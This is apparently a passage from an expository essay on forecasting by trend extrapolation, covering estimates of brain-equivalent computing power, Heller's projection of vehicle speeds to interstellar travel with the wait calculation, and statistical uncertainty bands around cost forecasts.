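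Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about one-thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak. He expected machines with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s if the trend in computer prices continued.

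His target had already changed twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls an estimate of 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s, based on a count of switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴.

In the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach his target by about 2020 or 2030. His later target was ten times the power at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing power per dollar. If power per dollar doubled every two years, this change should have delayed the date by 13 years. But the new date was about 2030, because updated records showed that computing costs had begun to fall faster. The two revisions largely cancelled out, so the date's stability was not evidence that either input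 was accurate.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised forecasts of this type, used a higher target. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he put the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations a second for reproducing what each brain region does, and at 10¹⁹ for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. He expected $1,000 to buy the lower capacity around 2023. His growth curve steepens over time and reaches the higher capacity only about eight and a half years later.

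He had defended this tolerance for error at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), where Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the predicted date by nine years, a million by 17 years, and a billion by 26 years. The reasoning is correct, but these figures require computing power to double about every ten and a half months. If it doubled every two and a half years, an error of a factor of a billion would delay the date by 75 years.

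*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to narrow the target. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed, measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second. He found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. These are mainly estimates of what would be enough, and a cleverly designed system might need much less because it would not have to work the way a brain does.

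The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. To convert it into years, a forecaster needs a doubling time for hardware, and published values differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* analysed 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It also lists Bergal's 2019 estimate of 4.4 years. The table adds Epoch AI's newer figure for AI chips and the rate implied by Kurzweil's reply.

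| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Cost of four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's reply in 2000 | 0.87 years | 12 years |
| AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | 1.74 years | 23 years |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 33 years |
| Bergal's estimate for graphics processors | 4.4 years | 58 years |

With a doubling time of 2.46 years, the whole of Carlsmith's plausible range corresponds to a 33-year window for the hardware date, even if the growth rate is known exactly. Estimates in the wider literature vary much more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, although it describes some of them as not credible. Those sixteen orders of magnitude correspond to 131 years at the same doubling time.

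Uncertainties about the target and the rate also reinforce each other. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its function. AI Impacts lists their dates for three levels of detail, with separate projections for ordinary computers and supercomputers.

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers | Gap |
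|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons exchanging pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 23 years |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 35 years |
| Chemical processes within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 43 years |

Raising the target from 10¹⁸ to 10²² delays the date by 26 years on the slower trend and 14 on the faster one, which almost doubles the gap between the two trends' dates. A more recent estimate, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the requirement at the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are NVIDIA AI chips. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, that fourfold range moves the date by only three and a half years, but the estimate assumes a particular way of simulating the brain.

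The older hardware forecasts can now be compared with actual prices. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought a peak of about 9 × 10¹³ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI. That is close to the 10¹⁴ that Moravec forecast for the 2020s, although the $1,000 covers only the chip and Moravec counted a different kind of operation. It is less than a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil expected for the same money by 2023. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2037.

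None of this shows whether 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ was the right target, and reaching the target does not by itself produce a machine that thinks. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of the range Carlsmith found plausible. Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create, and that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that hardware was not sufficient and argued separately that software would follow. Later forecasts of AI have used other targets, including the length of the tasks a system can complete.

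Anders Sandberg tried to include some of these other requirements in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He ran 100,000 scenarios, each with a randomly drawn computing requirement, growth curve and budget. The budgets ranged from $1 million to $1 billion, a difference equal to ten doublings. He also drew random dates for progress in brain scanning and neuroscience, and counted an emulation as possible only when all the requirements were in place. Among the scenarios that succeeded, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080.

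These dates used Koh and Magee's data on computing. When Sandberg used Nordhaus's data instead, the median date among successful scenarios moved from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. Hardware can permanently fall short of the target because he fitted S-curves, which level off. Across all scenarios, the chance of success is 40% by 2064 with Koh and Magee's data and about 25% by 2059 with Nordhaus's. With Nordhaus's data the chance never reaches 50%, so the full set of scenarios has no median date. Sandberg warned that many of the inputs were his own guesses.

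## What do two centuries of speed records say about reaching the stars?

Vehicle speeds are a good example of how the inputs affect a forecast date. Heller published every number behind his projection, so a reader can change one at a time and see how the date changes.

### From a locomotive to Voyager 1

The record starts with Richard Trevithick's Penydarren, the first steam locomotive, which made about 4 km/h in 1804. Heller rounds this to 1 metre per second. The record ends with Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, which was leaving the solar system at about 17,000 metres per second in 2015. Speed therefore rose 17,000-fold in 211 years, or by 14.05 doublings:

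h = 211 / log₂(17,000) = 15.0 years

r = 17,000^(1/211) − 1 = 4.72% a year

Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-scale sails to the stars with lasers, aims for 20% of the speed of light, or about 60,000 km/s. At that speed, a sail would cover the 4.3 light-years to Alpha Centauri in a little over 20 years. The target is 11.8 doublings above Voyager 1's speed, which would take 177 years at 15 years per doubling, and Heller calculates that the historical trend would reach it in 2191. Starshot's nominal launch date is about 2040, when the trend would have reached only 54 km/s, so success would put the project about 150 years ahead of the trend. Heller works out what follows if this growth continues, but doesn't claim that it will.

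The line fits the records between its two ends only roughly. It gives 219 km/h for 1893, when the fastest train reached 181 km/h, according to *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979). German rocket planes reached about 1,000 km/h in the 1940s, less than half the line's value for 1944. Voyager 1 was far above the line by about 1980, when it had reached its speed after passing Jupiter and Saturn. The line gives 3.4 km/s for that year and doesn't reach Voyager 1's speed until 35 years later.

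In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) had assumed much slower growth, with a rate of 1.4% a year and a nominal doubling time of 100 years. These cannot both describe speed, because a speed that grows by 1.4% a year doubles in 50 years. They would agree if the 1.4% referred to energy, since 1.4% more energy a year gives only about 0.7% more speed, which doubles in 100 years. Starting from Voyager 1 in 2015, speeds would reach 20% of light speed in about 2600 if they doubled every 50 years, and in about 3190 if they doubled every 100 years. Kennedy's rate differs so much from Heller's because he considered the growth of civilisation as a whole and did not fit a line to vehicle speeds.

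### Which speeds belong at the two ends?

Changing either the first or the last speed by a factor of two changes Heller's doubling time by only about a year, but with nearly twelve doublings still to go, it moves the date by 11 to 31 years. The table shows the recalculated date for several changes.

| Change | Doubling time | Date of 20% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 years | 2191 |
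| First speed halved | 14.0 years | 2180 |
| First speed doubled | 16.2 years | 2205 |
| Last speed doubled | 14.0 years | 2166 |
| Last speed halved | 16.2 years | 2222 |
| Doubling time set to 10 years | 10 years | 2133 |
| Doubling time set to 20 years | 20 years | 2251 |
| Parker Solar Probe in 2024 as the last value | 12.5 years | 2128 |

Heller draws a strip around his estimate, bounded by the doubling times of 10 and 20 years. He states no probability for this tolerance, but he considers it wide enough to cover the "somewhat arbitrary choice of the reference speeds".

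A factor of two may be too small an allowance for the first speed. Lienhard lists another Trevithick railway at 20 mph in 1808, nine times Heller's starting value. A line from that speed to Voyager 1 has a doubling time of 19 years and reaches the target in 2239. A commenter on *The Incentive Trap* (2017), an article about Heller's paper on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, objected that the chart leaves out horses and sailing ships, both faster than the first trains. Starting from a horse galloping at 30 mph in 1804 gives a doubling time of 20.5 years and a date of 2256, just beyond the edge of the strip. Heller can answer that his record covers artificial vehicles, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast people could make things move in 1804 should start with something at least as fast as a horse.

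Another reader thought Voyager's speed belonged in the 1970s. Moving it to the launch year, 1977, shortens the doubling time to 12.3 years and brings the date forward to 2122. The resulting line is hard to defend because it implies an outbound speed of about 144 km/s by 2015, more than eight times the actual record. Heller's dating is better because in 2015, 17 km/s was still the highest speed of any craft leaving the solar system.

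That speed was still the record in 2025, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025). Extending the data to 2025 with the speed unchanged gives a doubling time of 15.7 years and a date of 2210, so the forecast slipped by 18 years in a decade. Each year without a new record delays the date by about 1.8 years. One year of that delay comes from the later starting point, and the rest comes from the lower average growth rate.

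In December 2024 the Parker Solar Probe passed 6.1 million kilometres above the Sun's surface at 191.2 km/s, eleven times the speed of Voyager 1. Using that speed as the last value brings the date forward by 63 years, to about 2128. But Voyager's 17 km/s is the relevant speed for a trip to another star, because it is what remains after the probe has almost finished climbing away from the Sun. Parker gained its speed by falling towards the Sun and loses it again on the way out. At its closest approach a craft needs about 197 km/s to escape the Sun's gravity, so Parker stays in orbit and will never leave the solar system.

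A fairer comparison for Parker is with the two Helios probes of the 1970s, which reached about 70 km/s near the Sun. From Helios to Parker, top speed went through 1.4 doublings in 48 years, or one every 33 years. By this measure, speed has grown less than half as fast as Heller's average. A dive towards the Sun can still help an outbound mission if the craft fires an engine at its closest approach, though no probe has yet done this on the way to the stars. Adding 10 km/s at that point would leave Parker with roughly 40 km/s far from the Sun, more than twice the speed of Voyager 1.

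### When is the best time to launch?

If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves early may arrive to find that later travellers overtook it. A. E. van Vogt used this plot in his 1944 story "Far Centaurus". Kennedy called the temptation to keep postponing the trip an incentive trap, and proposed the wait calculation to avoid it. The calculation adds the years of waiting to the years of travel and finds the launch date with the smallest total.

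Let τ₀ be the travel time at today's speed. A ship that leaves after t years arrives after a total of

t + τ₀ · 2^(−t/h)

Waiting one more year costs a year and shortens the trip by a fraction of about ln 2/h. Waiting therefore pays only while the trip would take longer than h/ln 2 years. At that point the saving equals the cost, and the best wait is

t_min = (h/ln 2) · ln(τ₀ · ln 2/h)

If speed doubles every 15 years, the threshold is a travel time of 21.6 years. Once a ship can reach a star in less time than that, no later ship can arrive earlier, even though it would be faster. Distance and speed matter only because they determine the travel time.

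Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. Centauri Dreams quotes his calculation, in which a ship travelling at 150 km/s today would take 12,000 years. If speed doubles every 100 years, waiting 690 years shortens the trip to 100 years, for a total of 790. The formula gives a slightly shorter total, with a 638-year wait and a 144-year journey. These figures are close to the 635-year wait and 145-year journey in a passage from Kennedy that appears in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). That passage gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year, but if speed itself grew at that rate, the best journey would last 72 years. Heller reports a different total for the trip, 712 years from 2006.

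The table shows how the best plan depends on the doubling time, assuming, as Heller does, that a ship could already reach its target in 100 years.

| Doubling time | Best wait | Trip after waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 28 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| 15 years | 33 years | 22 years | 55 years |
| 20 years | 36 years | 29 years | 65 years |

Across the same range of doubling times, the date for 20% of light speed moves by 118 years, but the best wait moves by only eight. Slower growth lengthens the best wait because ships take longer to reach any given speed, but it also shortens it because each year of waiting gains less. For a 100-year trip, the two effects balance near a doubling time of 25 years, and the best wait never exceeds 37 years, whatever the growth rate.

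A wrong estimate of the doubling time also delays arrival only slightly. Mission planners who assume a doubling time of 15 years and wait 33 years to launch would arrive ten months later than necessary if the true doubling time were 10 years, and about two months later if it were 20. They can therefore choose a launch date without knowing the growth rate well, even though they could not predict when any particular speed will be available.

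This steadiness depends on already having a fairly fast ship. At Voyager's speed, a trip to Alpha Centauri would take about 76,000 years, and the best wait ranges from 124 years with a doubling time of 10 years to 227 years with a doubling time of 20. Most of that wait is the time needed for achievable speeds to increase, so the uncertainty in the crossing date carries over to it. A 100-year trip to Alpha Centauri requires 4.3% of light speed, about 760 times Voyager's speed.

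Heller also calculates the speed at which a mission to Alpha Centauri should launch rather than wait for faster technology. He gets 19.6% of light speed and treats its closeness to Starshot's 20% as support for the project's target. But this result depends on the 15-year doubling time. Without the small correction for relativity, the best launch speed is about 30% of light speed if the doubling time is 10 years and 15% if it is 20.

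The calculation assumes that progress continues whether or not anyone launches. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if every computer buyer waited for next year's model, the sales that pay for development would collapse and the faster model would never appear. The same doubt arose over cost trends, where production may drive the improvement. Kennedy thinks that growth depends on many connected sectors and is resilient. He adds that leaving earlier may prove better if the growth rate changes. The reader's objection seems stronger for a technology such as an interstellar sail, which has few other uses, than for computers.

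### What happens near the speed of light?

No object with mass can reach the speed of light, but Heller's trend line passes it in about 2227. The law fails somewhat earlier, because a ship moving faster than half the speed of light cannot double its speed.

Heller's repair is to let kinetic energy grow in place of speed, with a doubling time of h/2:

E(t) = E₀ · 2^(2t/h)

Energy can grow without limit even though speed can't. For a craft of mass M, relativity then gives the speed as

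v(t) = c · √(1 − [Mc² / (Mc² + E(t))]²)

where c is the speed of light. While E is tiny compared with Mc², the energy locked up in the craft's mass, this formula gives the same speeds as the original law. As E grows, the speed approaches c without reaching it. The table starts from 20% of light speed and keeps the 15-year doubling time.

| Years later | Speed under the original law | Speed under the energy law |
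|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of c | 20% of c |
| 15 | 40% | 38% |
| 30 | 80% | 66% |
| 45 | 160% | 90% |
| 60 | 320% | 99% |

Correcting for relativity delays the 2191 date by only about four months, because reaching 20% of light speed takes 3% more energy than the simple formula implies. The best wait before a 100-year trip to Alpha Centauri changes from 33.1 to 32.8 years. The correction matters more for distant stars, because it grows with speed and faster ships are worth waiting for. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, Heller puts the best launch speed at 57% of light speed. Ships would reach that speed 25 years after first reaching 20%. He concludes that if Starshot began operating within 45 years and its energy kept growing at the historical rate, probes could reach the ten nearest bright star systems within a century.

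If speeds keep growing at the historical rate of 4.72% a year, the kinetic energy of a craft of constant mass will grow by 9.7% a year. World energy production grew by an average of only 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007, as Millis (2011) found in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*. Spacecraft now use a minute share of that energy, so their share could grow for a long time, but not forever.

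Kinetic energy also depends on the craft's mass, which speed records leave out. Voyager 1 weighs 723 kg and has about 0.1 trillion joules of kinetic energy. A 10-gram sail at 20% of light speed would have 18.5 trillion, about one and a half times Millis's figure for the energy of a Space Shuttle launch. That is only 7.5 doublings more than Voyager's energy. If the energy given to a single probe doubled every seven and a half years from 2015, a 10-gram sail could reach the target speed in about 2071. A probe as heavy as Voyager could not do so until the 2190s.

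Millis used energy alone to forecast when the world could launch a 10-tonne probe that would reach Alpha Centauri and stop there within 75 years. He assumed that the world would devote the same share of its energy to the mission as the United States devoted to Shuttle launches in 1985, their busiest year. Even with perfectly efficient propulsion, the energy would not be available until 2463, with a range from 2247 to 7343.

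That range is wider than necessary. Millis raised and lowered the growth rate by 1.73 percentage points, the standard deviation of annual growth, but a 27-year average varies much less. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.33 points, and the range shrinks to 2395–2558. It is much harder to predict whether energy use will grow at the same average rate for another four centuries.

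### Earlier speed curves and the plateau

Forecasters were extrapolating from speed records long before Heller. In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a curve of top speeds to persuade people that space flight was near. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described it in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an extract from a 1961 article. According to Stine, the curve predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Science-fiction writers who had used an ordinary exponential curve expected space flight around 1975.

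Stine explained the curve as a series of overlapping curves, one for each kind of vehicle. Each kind improves quickly and then levels off near its practical limit, but a new kind takes over at a higher speed. Because the jumps had been getting larger and closer together, the combined curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic chart. He extended the bend and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The successful forecast covered four years and he reported it afterwards, so it was weak evidence for a curve he then extended by two decades.

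Like Stine, Clauser (1967) feared excessive caution more than excessive optimism. In *Conservatives*, a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study report, he complained that engineers kept imagining a natural barrier that would flatten curves such as the one for aircraft speed. But the curve for airliners had already flattened. According to IEEE Spectrum, the speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 km/h for ocean liners in 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has barely changed since. Had it kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at about 39,000 km/h, well above the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

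Airliners stopped getting faster without reaching a physical limit. Today's jets cruise at 480 to 510 knots, slightly slower than the 707's 525, and the MIT School of Engineering gives fuel economy as the main reason. Modern engines use less fuel per passenger but work best at lower speeds. Military and experimental aircraft slowed down too. Ammous (2017) notes in *Slowdown* that aeroplanes in service can no longer match speed records from four decades earlier. Lienhard anticipated this in 1979. He doubted that people had much motivation left to fly faster, since starting, stopping and turning already limited how quickly they could get anywhere.

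Crewed spacecraft show the same plateau. The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record in 1969, at 39,897 km/h on their return from the Moon. In April 2026, the crew of Artemis II reached 39,692 km/h (24,664 mph) on their own return, which NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* puts 130 mph short of the record. At Heller's average rate, the record would have risen about 14-fold in the 57 years between the two flights. Both crews were falling back to Earth from the Moon, and their speed depended much more on Earth's gravity than on the quality of the spacecraft.

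Heller's average doubling time of 15 years combines technologies that improved at very different rates. In Lienhard's data, between the late eighteenth century and the 1960s, the speed of land vehicles grew 1.86-fold every 30 years, while the speed of flight grew tenfold. The doubling times are about 34 and 9 years. Starting from Voyager's speed in 2015, growth at the rate for flight would reach 20% of light speed in 2121, and growth at the rate for land vehicles would reach it in 2410. Heller acknowledges that the record jumps whenever a new technology arrives, and he expects the long-run rate to account for such jumps. If so, the date depends on when the next new form of propulsion appears, which is hard to predict from the speeds of existing vehicles.

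## How are uncertainty bands drawn around a projection?

Heller chose the band around his speed projection by hand. In 2191, when the central line reaches 20% of light speed, the band's lower edge is at about 7,600 km/s, an eighth of that speed. Because he assigned no probability to the band, later speed records cannot show whether it is too narrow or too wide.

Statistical bands come with a probability, which can refer to either the trend line or a single future value. A confidence band shows where the true trend line might plausibly lie. A prediction interval should contain a future value with a stated probability, so it must also include the scatter of single values around the line. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, keeps the word "confidence" for quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as a slope, because a future value is not yet fixed when the forecaster states the interval.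 Forecasting what a device will cost in 2040 requires a prediction interval, but charts often show the confidence band, which is always narrower.

### Noise around a fixed line

If deviations from the trend are temporary, as in a trend-stationary model, a least-squares line through N points with scatter s² around it gives these two variances at time t:

Confidence band: s² · [1/N + (t − t̄)²/S]

Prediction interval: s² · [1 + 1/N + (t − t̄)²/S]

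As before, t̄ is the average year and S is the sum of the squared distances from it. The extra 1 accounts for the noise in the future value. In the five-point example, the line reaches 11 doublings in year 50. The 95% confidence band there extends 4.2 doublings to each side of the line, and the prediction interval extends 5.8. With more data the confidence band would shrink towards zero, but the prediction interval cannot be narrower than the noise.

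With yearly data, the prediction variance τ years after the last value is approximately

s² · (1 + 4/N + 12τ/N² + 12τ²/N³)

With 40 yearly values, the bracket is 1.33 for a forecast 20 years ahead, so the band is only 15% wider than noise alone would make it. At 40 years ahead, it is 30% wider. On a chart, the band's edges therefore stay nearly parallel far into the future.

Those parallel edges are wrong if shocks persist. If a factory finds a cheaper process and costs stay lower from then on, every later point lies below the old line. Least squares treats these points as independent evidence about the slope, although a single event moved them all. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) simulated records of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% a period and permanent shocks of about 5%. The usual formula gave the fitted slope a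 standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the slopes varied across the simulated records with a standard deviation of 0.51 points, twelve times as much. If each period is a year, the reported error implies a doubling time between 27 and 29 years, while the actual spread implies one between about 20 and 46.

Conversely, a forecaster who treats temporary noise as permanent reports far too much uncertainty. The standard error of the growth rate came out at 0.71 points when the actual spread was 0.07. Clements and Hendry's formulas give the effect on forecasts 20 years beyond a record of 40 yearly values. A band based on a fixed line is about 3.4 times too narrow if the shocks were permanent, and a band based on a random walk is about four times too wide if they were temporary.

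### Shocks that accumulate

In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent. If the drift is μ (negative for a falling cost) and the shocks have a standard deviation K, the yearly volatility, then after τ years the logarithm y of cost or performance stands at

y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

where the n's are the shocks still to come. The forecaster does not know μ and uses an estimate μ̂, the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ, and subtracting it from the actual value leaves

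error = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ) + (μ − μ̂)τ

The future shocks are independent of each other, so their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent too, so the two parts simply add:

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond build their forecasts on this formula. The term τ comes from accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. The two terms are equal when τ = m, where the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Beyond that point, the drift term is larger, and the band widens almost in proportion to time instead of to its square root.

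The formula for a fitted line also has a τ² term, 12τ²/N³. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, concluded that with estimated parameters the forecast variance grows with the square of the horizon under both models. The size of that growth differs greatly, however. With a 40-year record, τ² is divided by 40 for the random walk and by more than 5,000 for the line.

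The forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. If a short record happens to be calm, the calculated band will be too narrow. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, a similar bell curve with thicker tails, using m − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. Under Student's t-distribution, the multiplier is 2.03 with 37 yearly changes and 2.78 with five. With three changes, the expected squared error is infinite.

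### Transistor costs, twenty years ahead

Transistors have one of the longer cost records in Farmer and Lafond's data, with 38 yearly values that give 37 changes. The logarithm of the cost has a drift of −0.50 a year, equivalent to a 39% annual fall in cost, and a volatility of 0.24. Over 20 years, the drift lowers the logarithm by 10, so the central forecast is about 1/22,000 of the starting cost. The table shows the band around this forecast, first using all 37 changes and then as if only five were available, with the same drift and volatility.

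| | 37 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from accumulated shocks, K²τ | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Variance from the misestimated drift, K²τ²/m | 0.62 | 4.61 |
| Standard deviation of the log error | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Multiplier for 95% | 2.03 | 2.78 |
| Half-width of the band, in logs | 2.70 | 6.66 |
| Factor either way | about 15 | about 780 |
| Half-width divided by the yearly drift | 5 years | 13 years |

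With the full record, the cost after 20 years could be anywhere from 1/1,500 to 1/330,000 of today's. With a record of only five changes, the range is from 1/28 to 1/17,000,000. The future shocks are equally large in both cases, so the second band is wider mainly because the drift is estimated much less precisely from the short record.

The band's edges are equally far from the forecast on a logarithmic chart, but not in dollars. Chatfield points out that converting an interval back from logarithms doesn't change its probability of containing the actual cost, but does change what the central forecast means. In dollars, the central forecast is the median cost rather than the average, which is higher because of the long upper tail.

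Treating the same record as noise around a fixed line gives a much narrower band. If each year's deviation is temporary, a yearly volatility of 0.24 corresponds to a scatter of 0.17 around the line. The 95% band 20 years ahead is then a factor of 1.5 either way, compared with 15 for the random walk. The choice of model therefore matters far more here than any refinement of the multiplier, but statistical tests seldom settle which model is right. Farmer and Lafond consider most of their records much too short for such tests. Chatfield describes a case where a model with permanent shocks and one without both fitted the past plausibly. The model with permanent shocks had much wider intervals, which he judged more realistic because the series had jumped near its end.

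*Stochastic and deterministic trends* shows the same contrast in a textbook example using visitor numbers. Both models estimate growth of about 0.17 million visitors a year, but the band is much wider for the model that treats shocks as permanent. Similar growth estimates therefore don't show that two models have similar uncertainty bands.

### When one good year follows another

The formula treats each year's shock as independent of the year before, but in many records a year of fast progress tends to follow another. One reason is bookkeeping. A price averaged over a calendar year spreads a sudden drop in July over two yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year's change. For long records and long forecasts, Lafond and colleagues give a simple correction, which multiplies the variance by

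(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

The individual records were too short to estimate θ reliably, so Farmer and Lafond chose one value for all technologies. They got 0.25 by averaging the separate estimates and 0.63 by matching the size of the errors in past forecasts, and used 0.63. That value multiplies the variance by 1.9 and widens the band by 38%. The correction widens the band by at most 41%, when θ is 1.

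For transistor costs, θ = 0.63 raises the factor from 15 to about 39, which is equivalent to seven years of progress instead of five. Estimating θ from the transistor data alone gives only 0.19, and a factor of about 23. Using the common value of 0.63 may therefore make the band too wide for transistors, but an estimate of θ from 37 changes is itself uncertain.

The correction can change how likely an outcome appears. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt, using a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With the correction, their formula gives a median of $0.15 per watt in 2030 and a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%, compared with about 1.3% without the correction.

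A band around a Wright's law forecast has nearly the same form. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Lafond and colleagues' formula for the error variance is identical to the one for the random walk. If production grew unevenly in the past, the effect of experience on cost can be estimated more precisely, and the drift term shrinks, by about 15% for solar modules. However, the formula treats future production as known, so the band around a real forecast should be wider.

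### From a band of levels to a band of dates

Dividing the half-width of a band by the drift is a quick way to express the uncertainty in years, such as the 5 and 13 years for transistors. The result is rough because the band keeps widening after the central crossing date. A later crossing requires a larger forecast error, but it also allows more time for errors to accumulate.

If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the crossing date would have a standard solution. Let d be the distance to the target in natural logarithms and g the speed of progress towards it, both positive. In continuous time, the wait until a random walk first touches the target follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

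f(t) = d / (K√(2πt³)) · e^(−(d − gt)² / (2K²t))

The mean wait is d/g, the lead time from the simple growth law, and its variance is dK²/g³. For the transistor cost expected in 20 years, the standard deviation of the wait is 2.1 years, and 95% of waits fall between 16.1 and 24.5 years. For solar modules, the price expected in 20 years is about one-seventh of the starting price. The standard deviation of that wait is 6.7 years, and the 95% range is 10 to 36 years. The range extends further on the late side because a slow path leaves more time for shocks to delay it further.

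A price can reach a target and then rise above it again. With these parameters, a solar price has a 50% chance of reaching the target at least once within 19 years, but only a 44% chance of being at or below it at the end of that period. The first probability is useful to a buyer who can sign a contract as soon as the price is low enough. For a factory that must buy modules every year, where the price stays matters more.

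Farmer and Lafond calculate the second kind of probability for solar power and a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost has no trend. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about 11 years, in 2024. The rival's volatility does not affect that date, but it does affect how quickly the forecaster can become confident that solar is cheaper. By their formula, the chance that solar is cheaper in 2033 is 78% if the rival's cost stays constant, but 71% if it is as volatile as solar's.

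In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the crossing date is then a ratio with an uncertain number in the denominator. A workable method is to read the band sideways and find the dates at which its edges reach the target. With c as the multiplier from the t-distribution, these dates are the solutions of

(gτ − d)² = c²K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The late edge reaches the target only if g is greater than cK/√m, that is, only if the 95% interval for the drift excludes zero. The table applies the equation, without the correction for autocorrelation, to four cost records, each with a target that the central forecast reaches in 20 years.

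| Record | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes | Level band after 20 years | Dates at which the band reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | factor of 15 | 15 to 27 years |
| Geothermal electricity | −0.049 | 0.022 | 25 | factor of 1.3 | 15 to 27 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | factor of 5.7 | 9 to 59 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.080 | 38 | factor of 2.4 | 4 years to no limit |

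Transistors and geothermal electricity have almost the same range of dates, although the uncertainty in level is a factor of 15 for transistors and 1.3 for geothermal electricity. The width of a date band depends on the ratio of volatility to drift, which is a little under a half for both. Across their 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement, by about 0.76 for each unit of drift. So faster technologies usually have wider bands in level, but not necessarily in time.

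For solar modules, the projected time to reach the target ranges from 10 to 36 years if the drift is known, and from 9 to 59 years if it is estimated. Correcting for autocorrelation widens the range to between about 7 and almost 120 years. For aluminium, the 95% interval for the drift runs from a fall of 4.8% a year to a rise of 0.4%, so the data don't rule out never reaching the target. A forecaster can still give a lower limit for the date, or the probability of reaching the target by a given year, but any finite upper limit would come from an assumption rather than the data.

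The quick conversion is very inaccurate for the short transistor record. Its half-width of 13 years gives a range of 7 to 33 years, but reading the band horizontally gives 12 to 53 years.

### Simulated bands

These formulas apply to straight-line trends with well-behaved shocks. For more complicated models, forecasters simulate many possible futures and take the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of them.

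One way to draw an uncertainty band is the bootstrap, which uses the model's past errors instead of an assumed bell curve. For transistor costs, the computer would draw 20 of the 37 yearly changes at random, allowing repeats, add them up to make one possible future, and repeat this thousands of times. This covers only the accumulated shocks, because every future has the same estimated drift on average. To include error in the drift, the computer must also draw an artificial past of 37 changes each time and estimate the drift again from it. Without that step, the transistor band would be about a fifth too narrow with 37 past changes and less than half its proper width with five.

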